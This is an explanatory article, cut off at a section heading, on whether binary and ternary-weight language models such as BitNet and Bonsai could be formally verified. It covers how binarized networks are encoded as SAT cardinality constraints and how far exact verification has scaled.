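# Could binary and ternary weights make language models formally verifiable?

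## Low-bit language models and the argument that they could be verified

In a low-bit language model, each weight (a number set during training) takes one of a handful of values, as few as two or three, compared with tens of thousands in an ordinary model. Companies build such models mainly because they fit on laptops and phones. Having so few possible values has also led to the idea that these models could be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet a stated requirement on every input. Many automatic provers work on yes-or-no statements, and small networks made entirely of one-bit numbers translate exactly into such statements. Researchers have proved properties of these networks this way. Language models with one-bit weights now exist, so perhaps someone could prove them safe too, or turn them into programs that a person can read. That argument rests on four separate premises,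 and stating them requires some technical terms.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights, that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The calculation runs in layers, and the numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations, which change with every input. Each unit of a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the next layer's input. Because all the neurons in a layer share the same inputs, their weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and running a network consists mostly of multiplying these matrices by lists of activations.

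Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft model with a list of 128,256 tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of activations and sends these through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which computes how strongly each earlier position bears on the current one and mixes their activations in those proportions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. After the last block, one more matrix produces a score for every token on the list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes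 through the same weights.

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Developers commonly release models with 16-bit weights, each of which can take at most 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take at most 16.

### Two or three values per weight

A binary weight is either −1 or +1. A ternary weight is −1, 0 or +1. Both definitions apply before multiplication by a scale factor, a stored number that restores the weights to a useful magnitude. For the ternary case, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet*, take the average absolute value β of a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns, divide every weight by it and round to the nearest permitted value (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

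$$\tilde W_{ij} = \max\left(-1,\ \min\left(1,\ \mathrm{round}(W_{ij}/\beta)\right)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

If β is 0.02, a weight of 0.013 becomes +1, a weight of 0.007 becomes 0 and a weight of −0.05 becomes −1. For binary weights, the same group subtracts the matrix's mean from each weight and keeps only the sign. During training, the computer also keeps a high-precision copy of each weight so that small corrections can add up until they change the rounded value. Running the finished model requires only the rounded values and the scales.

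Ternary weights save memory. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, hence the "1.58" in several model names, though real files need slightly more. Smaller weights also make generation faster. When a model writes text for a single user, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) point out in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* that the time per token therefore tracks the number of bits per weight.

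Binary and ternary weights save energy because the hardware can subtract, skip or add instead of multiplying by −1, 0 or +1. Applying an m-by-n weight matrix to p activation vectors takes mnp multiplications in an ordinary network, but only about mp + np in BitNet, which uses them all for rescaling. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 30-billion-parameter network processing a 512-token input would use 5.21 joules for multiplications at 16 bits and 0.06 joules with binary weights. They calculated these figures from the typical energy use of single operations on a modern chip, not from measurements on a device. Ma and colleagues concede that current graphics processors are not designed for such arithmetic.

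In all of this work, the activations keep more precision than the weights. Wang and colleagues rounded activations only to 8 bits, because activations tolerate rounding less well than weights do. Georganas and colleagues' programs for running ternary models multiply the weights by 16-bit or 8-bit activations, depending on the processor. A "binarized network" is one whose weights and activations are both one-bit, so none of the language models below qualifies, although their makers often call them "1-bit".

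### The models of late 2026

Developers make a low-bit model either by training it with low-bit weights from the start or by converting a finished model.

BitNet b1.58 2B4T is the best-known example of the first way. Microsoft trained it from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, with ternary weights and 8-bit activations. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) counts 2,084,044,800 ternary weights in it, and Georganas and colleagues measured 42% of them as zero. By Microsoft's figures, excluding the table that turns tokens into activations, it needs 0.4 GB of memory. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, a full-precision model of similar size, needs 2.6 GB. BitNet averages 54.19 points and Qwen 55.23 on the same tests.

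In 2025, converting existing models seemed to work less well than training with low-bit weights from the start. Ma and colleagues tested two converted models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both averaged about ten points below BitNet b1.58 2B4T despite being three to four times its size. PrismML, a company founded by researchers from Caltech, has since reported better results from converting Alibaba's Qwen models. In July 2026, its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presented a 27-billion-parameter model in ternary and binary versions, which by the company's count kept 95% and 90% of the original's benchmark score. In September, PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported 98.2% for a stronger ternary version. The newest version is Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, released on November 24, 2026. At 1.76 bits per weight, including scale factors, its 27 billion weights take up about 5.9 GB, compared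 with 53.8 GB for the 16-bit original.

| Model | Weights | Origin | Size | Maker's average score, against a full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) | ternary | trained from scratch | 0.4 GB | 54.19 against 55.23 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B (July 2026) | binary | converted | 3.9 GB | 76.1 against 85.0 (Qwen3.6 27B) |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B (July 2026) | ternary | converted | 5.9 GB | 80.5 against 85.0 (Qwen3.6 27B) |
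| Ternary Bonsai 2 27B (September 2026) | ternary | converted | 5.9 GB | 83.9 against 85.4 (Qwen3.8 27B) |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B (November 2026) | ternary | converted | 5.9 GB | 82.1 against 84.3 (Qwen3.8 27B) |

The test suites differ between releases, so the scores can only be compared within a row. The sizes are also the makers' own figures and are slightly idealized. For example, the ternary file that PrismML shipped in July was about 7.2 GB, according to PyTorchKR's *Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

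The averages may be misleading. In *Bonsai 2 27B*, on the German news site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) noted that nobody outside the company had checked the 98.2% figure, and that one early user saw the model fall into a loop and reason wrongly. PrismML's later figures support some of that doubt. Its *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* reports that the September model scored 60.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 80.6 for the original. On DeepSWE, another coding test, it scored 0, compared with 30.1 for the original. So a model can keep 98% of an average score and still lose an entire ability. The November version recovers most of the loss, scoring 75.6 and 27 on those two tests. There is still little outside evidence. In *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop*, Cornelißen (2026) mentions a user who tried both versions on eight long tasks.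 Each version solved five, though the newer one needed 17% fewer steps.

Many ternary models come from makers other than these two. Georganas and colleagues examined 29 ternary models in seven families, from 99 million parameters to a converted Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Those trained from scratch include the TriLM models, with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and BitCPM-CANN, with up to 8 billion. In *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, Veldanda (2026) trained networks of only 60,000 parameters, with and without ternary weights, on equal amounts of text. Ternary weights raised the prediction error by 5.3% in the best transformer and by 28.1% in a recurrent design, but the transformers kept a larger share of their parameters in full precision, which makes the two increases harder to compare. Wang and colleagues report that in their experiments the penalty disappears at about 3 billion parameters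 and above.

### What it means to verify a network

Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. For an image classifier, the specification might be that the answer stays "stop sign" if no pixel of a particular picture changes by more than a given amount. The verifier then has to prove that the network satisfies the specification on every input it covers.

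Testing cannot do this unless there are few enough inputs to run them all. With a list of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ prompts of exactly ten tokens, so even an enormous test leaves nearly all of them untried. Passing the test may be good evidence about typical prompts, but it is weak evidence about the rare prompt that an attacker would look for.

A verification method is sound if it never approves a network that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every network that satisfies it. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound but useless. Many fast methods are also sound but incomplete, settling some cases and giving up on others. Exact verification is both sound and complete, so it always reaches a correct yes or no if given enough time, though that may be a very long time.

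One of the main tools for exact verification is the SAT solver. It takes a Boolean formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds an assignment of values that makes the formula true or proves that none exists. For example, suppose a formula requires that a or b is true, that c is true if a is, and that c is false. Then a must also be false, so b must be true. If the formula also requires b to be false, no assignment satisfies it. To verify a network this way, a researcher writes a formula stating that some permitted input leads to a forbidden output. An assignment that makes the formula true identifies such an input, while a proof that none exists shows that the network meets the specification.

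Such a proof covers only the numbers that went into the formula. This matters for low-bit models because the version that developers ship can differ from the one they trained. Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned a small ternary model from the Falcon-E family on school arithmetic, then exported it with the model maker's own tool. Accuracy fell from 58.79% to 0.78%. Much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient count put the exported model at 47.07%. With other training settings, the export did no detectable harm. Still, a proof about the model before export would not reliably apply to the version that users received. For the same reason, a proof about a Bonsai model would not carry over to the Qwen model it is based on.

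People sometimes confuse formal verification with cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer. A company can publish a digital fingerprint of its weights and attach to an answer a short proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and so knows that the company did not substitute a cheaper model. The proof covers only that prompt and answer, and it is valid even if the answer is false or dangerous. Formal verification checks whether the answers to all the prompts covered by a specification are acceptable.

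### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for verifying low-bit language models goes like this.

1. **Few-valued weights turn each neuron into a logical condition.** If a weight can only add an input, subtract it or ignore it, then a neuron amounts to a statement such as "at least 40 of these 70 conditions hold", and a network amounts to a large formula built from such statements.
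2. **Solvers can decide the resulting formulas at the size of a language model.** SAT solvers already handle very large formulas from chip design and software checking. The premise is that they, or their successors, can cope with billions of weights.
3. **Discrete weights let someone extract a readable program.** A matrix of −1s, 0s and +1s looks more like a wiring diagram than a table of decimals does, and a zero marks a connection that is simply absent. Perhaps a person or a tool could recover from it a program that computes the same thing.
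4. **There is a formal property worth deciding.** Someone can write down a condition on prompts and outputs, exact enough for a solver, such that a model which satisfies it is safer in a sense that people care about.

The argument offers two routes to a safe model, with different premises. Proof by solver needs a logical formula, a solver that can handle it and a property to check. Extraction would avoid the solver's limits by turning a language model, or some critical part of it, into a few thousand lines of ordinary code, which engineers could review and check with existing program-verification tools. But even readable code can't be proved safe until someone defines what safe means for it.

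## How a binarized network becomes a logical formula

The first premise, that few-valued weights turn each neuron into a logical condition, is true of binarized networks, whose weights and activations are both one-bit. Two groups showed this independently. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) presented the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network, a formula that agrees with the network on every input. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg et al., 2017) treated the network as a digital circuit and used tools from chip design. Researchers have since found better ways to solve the resulting formulas, but the translation has barely changed, and it needs only school algebra.

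### From a weighted sum to a count

In a binarized network, each input to a neuron is 0 or 1. The neuron adds a constant called the bias to its weighted sum and outputs 1 exactly when the total is at least 0. Many of these networks also allow ternary weights. Suppose a neuron has five inputs with weights +1, −1, +1, 0 and +1, and a bias of −2. It outputs 1 when

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 0\cdot x_4 + x_5 \ge 2.$$

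Only the minus sign keeps this from being a simple count. Because x₂ is either 0 or 1, its negation ¬x₂ ("not x₂") equals 1 − x₂, so −x₂ is the same as ¬x₂ − 1. Substituting that and moving the 1 to the right-hand side gives

$$x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 + x_5 \ge 3.$$

Every term is now a statement that is either true (1) or false (0). The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least three of the four statements "x₁", "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₅" are true. A condition that "at least k of these n statements are true" is called a cardinality constraint. The input x₄ has dropped out. Jia and Rinard (2020) use the same steps for every neuron in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. They keep the inputs with weight +1, negate those with weight −1, delete those with weight 0, and raise the threshold by the number of negative weights.

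Other designs use −1 and +1 as the two activation values. An input then adds 1 to the sum if it agrees with its weight and subtracts 1 if it disagrees, so m agreements among n inputs give a sum of 2m − n, and the condition is again a minimum number of agreements. Cheng and colleagues give an example with five inputs, one of them a constant that serves as the bias. Three agree with their weights and two don't, so the sum is 1 and the neuron outputs +1. A circuit can get the same result without signed arithmetic by comparing each input bit with its weight bit, counting the matches and checking that there are at least three, which is half of five rounded up.

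### Batch normalization becomes part of the threshold

Most binarized networks have one more step between the sum and the output. Batch normalization takes the neuron's sum s plus its bias b, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a trained number α and adds another trained number γ. All of these are ordinary decimals, which might seem to spoil the logic. But they stay fixed after training, so when α is positive the whole condition rearranges to a threshold on s:

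$$\alpha\,\frac{s+b-\mu}{\sigma}+\gamma \ \ge\ 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \ \ge\ \mu - b - \frac{\sigma\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is always a whole number, so rounding the right side up to the next whole number doesn't affect whether the inequality holds.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) gives an example of a neuron with three inputs valued −1 or +1, three weights of +1, and the constants b = −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. The threshold is −0.37 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.87. With m inputs at +1, the sum is 2m − 3, which reaches the threshold when m is at least 1.065. Since m is a whole number, at least two of the three inputs must be +1, so the five constants reduce to the integer 2. Changing μ from −0.37 to −0.2 would raise the cut-off from 1.065 to 1.15 without changing the neuron's behavior.

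If α is negative, the inequality flips and the neuron outputs 1 when *at most* k of its n statements are true. This means at least n − k of their negations are true, so the condition is still a cardinality constraint. If α is zero, the neuron's output is constant. A single scale factor that multiplies all of a neuron's weights can be absorbed into the threshold in the same way, though several different scale factors within one neuron would not be.

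### From neurons to a network, and from a network to a question

Each neuron gets a variable v for its output and a rule that v is true if and only if the neuron's cardinality constraint holds. The next layer uses these variables as its inputs. The formula for the whole network requires all the rules to hold at once.

The network's input and output need extra handling. Images arrive as gray levels, not bits, so Narodytska and colleagues added an initial step that turns each pixel into a single bit, which reduced accuracy by less than one percent. Jia and Rinard kept several levels per pixel. They wrote a pixel that can range from *a* to *b* as *a* plus the sum of *b* − *a* true-or-false variables, with clauses that force these variables to become true in order. Each variable enters the first layer's counts as a separate statement.

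A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the formula has to compare scores. Narodytska and colleagues subtract one class's score from another's. Inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel, and the rest count double. Dividing by two leaves one more cardinality constraint. This only works if the scores share a scale, so Jia and Rinard gave the last layer's batch normalization one scale for all classes instead of one per class. In their test, a small image classifier reached 55.22% accuracy with this restriction and 54.74% without it.

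The formula still needs a question. For a robustness query, the researcher picks an input g and asks whether any input x that differs from it in at most ε bits gets a different answer. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance. Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, define the query in this way. With N for the network, the solver looks for an x such that

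$$\mathrm{Hamming}(x, g) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad N(x) \ne N(g).$$

The distance limit is a cardinality constraint that allows at most ε input bits to change. "Bit i has changed" is written as xᵢ if the original bit was 0 and ¬xᵢ if it was 1. Any x that satisfies the whole formula is a counterexample, and if there is none, the network is robust around g.

To build a query, Cheng and colleagues turned every neuron into a small circuit module, wired the modules together, and added one that outputs 1 when the network does something undesirable, such as classifying one picture as both a priority-road sign and a stop sign with high confidence. The combined circuit has a single output, which should always be 0. Chip designers routinely check circuits of this kind, so existing tools could convert it into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver.

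### A network small enough to check by hand

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* also contains a complete network with three inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. With activations of 0 and 1, it looks like this:

| Neuron | Weights | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | +1, +1, +1 | at least 2 of: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| v₂ | +1, −1, +1 | at least 1 of: x₁, not x₂, x₃ |
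| v₃ | −1, +1, +1 | at least 1 of: not x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| v₄ | +1, +1, −1 | at least 1 of: x₁, x₂, not x₃ |
| v₅ | −1, −1, +1 | at least 1 of: not x₁, not x₂, x₃ |
| y (output) | all +1 | all 5 of: v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |

On the input 000, v₁ is 0 and so the output is 0. Could changing one bit turn the output into 1?

A counterexample would need the output y to be 1, which requires all five hidden neurons to be 1. For v₁ to be 1, at least two of the inputs must be 1. But the distance limit allows at most one input to differ from 0, so no counterexample exists, and the network is robust to any one-bit change of 000. This three-step proof did not involve running the network on any of the changed inputs.

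With a limit of two changed bits, the output must still be 1, so v₁ again requires at least two inputs to be 1. The limit allows no more than two, so exactly two inputs are 1. No rule determines which two, so a solver has to guess. If it guesses that x₃ is 0, then x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and all three statements under v₅ are false. But v₅ has to be 1, so x₃ must be 1 in any counterexample. The solver can next guess that x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The statement "x₁" then satisfies v₂ and v₄, and "x₃" satisfies v₃ and v₅. No constraint is violated, so the input 101 is a counterexample. It differs from 000 in two bits, and the network outputs 1.

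Trying all eight combinations of the three inputs would have been just as easy. The output is 1 on 011, 101 and 111 and 0 on the rest, so it is 1 exactly when x₃ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The method is useful when there are hundreds of inputs and a single deduction can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

A solver can also check whether two networks always give the same output. Narodytska and colleagues encode both networks with shared inputs and ask the solver for an input on which the outputs differ. If none exists, the networks are equivalent. In the network above, setting all nine weights that lead into v₂, v₃ and v₄ to zero makes those neurons always output 1 but changes none of the network's answers on the eight possible inputs. A small edit can still break equivalence: if v₁ loses its connection to x₂ and requires both x₁ and x₃ instead, the answer on 011 changes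 from 1 to 0.

### Expanding the counts into clauses

Most SAT solvers take a list of clauses that must all hold, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". They don't accept cardinality constraints directly, so the first way to give them a binarized network is to rewrite each constraint as clauses.

Doing this naively takes too many clauses when there are many statements. "At least three of these four" means that no two of the statements are both false, which takes one clause for each pair, or six in all. "At least 40 of these 70" takes one clause for every group of 31 statements, or about 7 × 10¹⁹.

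Extra variables for a running total solve the problem. Narodytska and colleagues used the sequential counter, which comes from Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. Call the statements l₁, l₂ and so on, and let the variable r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i statements are true. Then

$$r(i,j) \iff r(i-1,j)\ \ \text{or}\ \ \big(l_i \ \text{and}\ r(i-1,j-1)\big).$$

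In words, the total has reached j either because it had already done so, or because it stood at j − 1 and the new statement is true. For the five-input neuron above, with all inputs equal to 1, the counter fills in like this:

| Statement | Value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far | At least 3 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | true | true | false | false |
| not x₂ | false | true | false | false |
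| x₃ | true | true | true | false |
| x₅ | true | true | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's output. A counter for "at least 40 of 70" has 2,800 entries and needs roughly four clauses for each, or about 11,000 clauses. That is manageable for one neuron, but the total grows with the number of neurons. Narodytska and colleagues' digit classifiers had only 500 hidden neurons, and their formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

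The sequential counter grows in proportion to n times k. Sinz's other encoding is more compact, needing only 2n extra variables and 7n clauses, but the sequential counter lets a solver detect a violated count by simple deduction, without guessing. Another option, the cardinality network, sorts the statements so that the true ones come first and then checks position k. Its size grows with n times the square of log k. But when Jia and Rinard (2020) tried it on a few networks in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks (Supplementary Material)*, it was not consistently faster, because the thresholds were too low for the better growth rate to matter. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux recently found further savings in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, refuting a conjecture about the smallest encoding of "at most one of n". Such savings are limited, because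 Sinz proved that the number of clauses must grow at least in proportion to n.

Cheng and colleagues made the formula smaller by letting neurons share counters. If several neurons in a layer have identical weights on some group of inputs, they can all use one counter for that group. For instance, two neurons that both have weights +1, −1, +1 on their first three inputs need only one partial count for those three. Such matches are common when each weight has only two possible values, whereas decimal weights would almost never match. Finding the best way to share counters is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so the group used a fast approximate method. It halved the solving time in most of their tests.

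### Building the count into the solver

The second way is to extend the solver to handle counts directly, without expanding them into clauses. Modern SAT solvers alternate between guessing a variable's value and deducing what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they identify which guesses caused it, add a clause that forbids that combination, and back up. The original conditions don't have to be clauses for this procedure to work, as long as the solver can draw deductions from them.

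For a neuron with output v and the condition "at least k of n", Yang and colleagues give four rules of deduction:

- If k statements are true, v is true.
- If n − k + 1 statements are false, v is false.
- If v is true and n − k statements are false, all the others are true.
- If v is false and k − 1 statements are true, all the others are false.

In the five-input example, n is 4 and k is 3. Once the solver has set v to true and x₂ to 1, the statement "not x₂" is false and the other three statements must be true, so x₁, x₃ and x₅ must all be 1. To apply the rules, the solver only has to track how many of the neuron's statements are true and how many are undecided. Each neuron remains a single constraint, with no extra variables.

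Jia and Rinard built the first solver of this kind for binarized networks, and it verified them more than a hundred times faster than the unmodified solver. Solvers like this are also useful outside neural networks. In *From Clauses to Klauses*, Reeves, Heule and Bryant found cardinality constraints in over 64% of the formulas from the SAT Competition, the field's regular contest, and added direct support for them to a leading general-purpose solver.

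A drawback is that the usual proof formats, which let an independent program check a standard solver's answer, have no steps for reasoning about counts. Yang and colleagues extended both the format and the checker. In the process, they found that their own solver was drawing false conclusions about neurons whose output was 0, a bug that was hard to expose through ordinary testing. Even when the formula is exact, the verdict can be wrong if the solver has a bug.

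Integer programming uses the same counts in a different form. It searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) describes each neuron with two of them. If c is the number of true statements in the five-input example, the inequalities are equivalent to c ≥ 3v and c ≤ 2 + 2v. Setting v to 1 forces c to be 3 or 4, and setting it to 0 forces c to be at most 2. But solvers begin by allowing fractions. With v at one half, c can be anywhere between 1.5 and 3, so the early estimates rule out very little. Kim and Luedtke add further inequalities, one layer at a time, to tighten these estimates.

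*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) turns each count into a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with about k(n − k) nodes. Combining the diagrams for a whole network lets a verifier count exactly how many nearby inputs change the answer, rather than only check whether one exists.

### One-bit activations and a single count

All of these methods depend on the network having one-bit activations and on each neuron reducing to a single whole-number count. Changing one of these features at a time shows what each contributes.

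A neuron with one-bit activations still computes a logical condition when its weights are decimals. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.3x₃ ≥ 0.6 is equivalent to "x₁ and (not x₂ or x₃)". But its output no longer depends only on how many of the statements "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true. The neuron outputs 1 when only "x₁" and "not x₂" are true, but 0 when only "not x₂" and "x₃" are true. One-bit activations are therefore enough to make a neuron logical, and weights of equal size also make the logic compact because the condition can be written as a count.

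Low-bit language models combine low-precision weights with higher-precision activations. Each of BitNet b1.58 2B4T's 8-bit activations can take up to 256 values. Encoding one the way Jia and Rinard encode pixels would take up to 255 true-or-false variables. Writing it in binary takes only eight, but the bits then stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the formula has to describe addition with carrying instead of a count. The neuron's result is also many-valued, so a single threshold can't describe it. If the activations are 16-bit decimals, the sum may not be a whole number, and rounding the threshold is no longer safe.

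An exact formula is still possible in principle, since a computer's arithmetic is ultimately made of logical operations, but it can be very large. Narodytska and colleagues rejected a direct translation of integer arithmetic into clauses even for binarized networks, because the formulas would have become too large. They expected networks with several bits per weight to be even harder. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers working on networks with multi-bit numbers usually use solvers that reason about fixed-length binary arithmetic.

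Low-bit weights alone still allow activations to take many values. They also don't guarantee a single count, because a row of ternary weights with several scale factors produces a sum of several counts, each multiplied by a different decimal.

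## How far exact checking of binarized networks has scaled

The second premise is that solvers can decide these formulas for networks as large as language models. So far, researchers have used them on binarized networks built for much simpler tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, classifying tiny photographs or preventing aircraft collisions. Jia and Rinard trained the largest of these networks to be easy to check. It has about 2.5 million weights, while the language model BitNet b1.58 2B4T has more than 800 times as many.

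### Early experiments

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. Narodytska and colleagues trained binarized networks with 500 hidden neurons and about 198,000 weights on MNIST and on two harder versions, one with rotated digits and one with pictures behind the digits. For each version, they picked 200 images that the network classified correctly. They asked whether changing each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 gray levels could produce a wrong answer, and gave the solver 300 seconds per image.

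On plain MNIST, the solver settled 180 of the 200 queries when each pixel could change by one gray level and 191 when it could change by five, probably because larger changes made counterexamples easier to find. On the images with backgrounds, where counterexamples were rarer, it settled 191 queries at one gray level but only 107 at three, and the number of images it proved robust fell from 138 to 20. These queries were also easier than the image size suggests, because the network first reduces each pixel to a single bit, so a change of a few gray levels matters only for pixels already close to the cut-off.

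*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* estimated how many violations there are, instead of checking only whether one exists. Almost any trained network makes a mistake somewhere near a given input, so a plain "not robust" is not very informative. The study's tool adds random conditions to the formula, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions, until only a few are left. If 20 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 20 × 2¹⁰, or 20,480 violations. With the study's settings, the estimate had at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

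Counting is harder than finding one violation, so the networks were smaller. They had between 70 and 400 hidden neurons and at most 51,410 parameters, and the digit images were 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels. The tool had 24 hours for each of 1,056 formulas and finished 1,025. Of the 31 it did not finish, 27 involved the largest design. That design was also the most accurate, at 88%. But for the queries that finished, changing exactly five pixels gave a wrong answer 39% of the time on average.

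### Training networks to suit the solver

In 2020, two groups made much larger networks checkable by changing the training. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, started with a network of 1,100 hidden neurons and 623,000 binary weights. The solver ran out of time or memory on every query. They then rounded small weights to zero during training, which made the weights ternary. The MNIST network kept only 32,000 non-zero weights, about 5% of the total, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. On two harder sets of images, accuracy rose. With a limit of 100 seconds, the solver settled at least 95% of the queries in all but one of the settings.

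Each zero weight removes an input from a neuron's count, so these ternary networks were far easier to check than binary ones, even though a ternary weight carries more information. The benefit depends on a high proportion of zeros. About 95% of the weights in this MNIST network were zero, compared with 42% in BitNet b1.58 2B4T.

The same group also trained neurons to be "stable", meaning that their output is the same for every input the query allows, so the solver can treat it as a constant. About 40% of the neurons became stable, and solving became three to six times faster. But this training can also make a network less robust. In one MNIST comparison, the number of images with a counterexample rose from 13 to 43 out of 100.

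Jia and Rinard found that in convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, the location of the zeros matters as much for solving time as their number. In a small MNIST network with ternary weights, 81% of the weights were zero, but only 16% of the first-layer weights were. The solver took 756 seconds per image on average. They then trained a separate on-off switch for each weight, which spread the zeros more evenly. In the new network, 84% of the weights were zero and the average time fell to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.35% compared with 97.59%.

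For their larger networks, even well-placed zeros were not enough, so Jia and Rinard also penalized high thresholds during training. Their solver represents each neuron as "at most b of these statements are true", where b is the threshold. If b is 2, three true statements settle the neuron's output, but if b is 148, the solver may have to guess many more values first. The table shows the effect of the penalty on networks also trained to resist attacks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

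| Large network | Average threshold | Average solving time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no penalty | 148.3 | 2,443 seconds | 98.88% |
| MNIST, with penalty | 2.7 | 0.005 seconds | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 123.8 | 206 seconds | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 2.1 | 0.009 seconds | 35.17% |

The first row understates the difficulty, because the solver hit a one-hour limit on 65% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under a standard attack from 15% to 25% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 54% to 35%, a drop that would be hard to accept in a product.

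With these methods, Jia and Rinard checked their networks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets within a limit of 120 seconds per image. They proved that the large network classified 77.59% of the MNIST images correctly however each pixel changed, up to 30% of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, the figure was 22.55%.

### Certified answers in 2025

The next major advance made checking faster and more trustworthy, but the networks did not get any bigger. Yang and colleagues' solver produces checkable proofs, and they formally verified the proof checker down to machine code. They tested the system on 960 robustness queries from the 2019 counting study, so their networks had at most 400 hidden neurons.

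A counterexample exists for 835 of the 960 queries, and anyone can confirm one by running the network on it. The other 125 require a proof that no counterexample exists. The new system did much better on these than a leading general-purpose solver that works on clauses. It also did much better on the harder task of counting the violations in all 960 queries.

| Task | Time limit | Certified using clauses | Certified by Yang and colleagues |
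|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that no counterexample exists | 500 seconds | 77 of 125 | 124 of 125 |
| Estimate the number of counterexamples | 5,000 seconds | 41 of 960 | 827 of 960 |

On the queries that both methods completed, the new system was 9 times as fast for the first task and 218 times as fast for the second. The older counting method did poorly mainly because every solution recorded in its certificates has to include a value for every extra variable in the clauses.

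This work exposed a bookkeeping error in the group's own solver. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver reverses the statements in its count, but the code that tracked those statements still used the old versions.

The 2020 solver could already handle this benchmark when proofs were not required. Yang and colleagues found that it answered all 960 yes-or-no queries in at most 309 seconds each, while their own solver needed at most 75 seconds.

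These queries can be answered without a solver, by testing every allowed image. In 600 of them, an attacker may change at most two of the 100 pixels, which allows only 5,051 different images. In the hardest queries, exactly five pixels change, which allows 75,287,520 images. Running the largest network on all of those takes about 4 × 10¹² additions, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds, and gives an exact count. The benchmark compares solvers fairly, but it doesn't show that they succeed where exhaustive testing would fail.

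Other queries from 2019 covered too many inputs to test exhaustively. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* also examined hidden triggers, which are patterns of pixels that an attacker has trained a network to respond to. In these queries, 96 pixels could vary freely, giving 2⁹⁶ possible images. Another set of queries, with 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, measured how often a network that predicts income would change its answer if only a person's race, gender or marital status changed. The tool answered 91 of these 96 trigger and fairness queries within 24 hours. However, the trigger worked on between 0.15% and 70% of inputs in the reported results, and random sampling can estimate shares of that size well. Formal counting would be more valuable for much rarer failures.

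### Whether fewer bits shorten solving time

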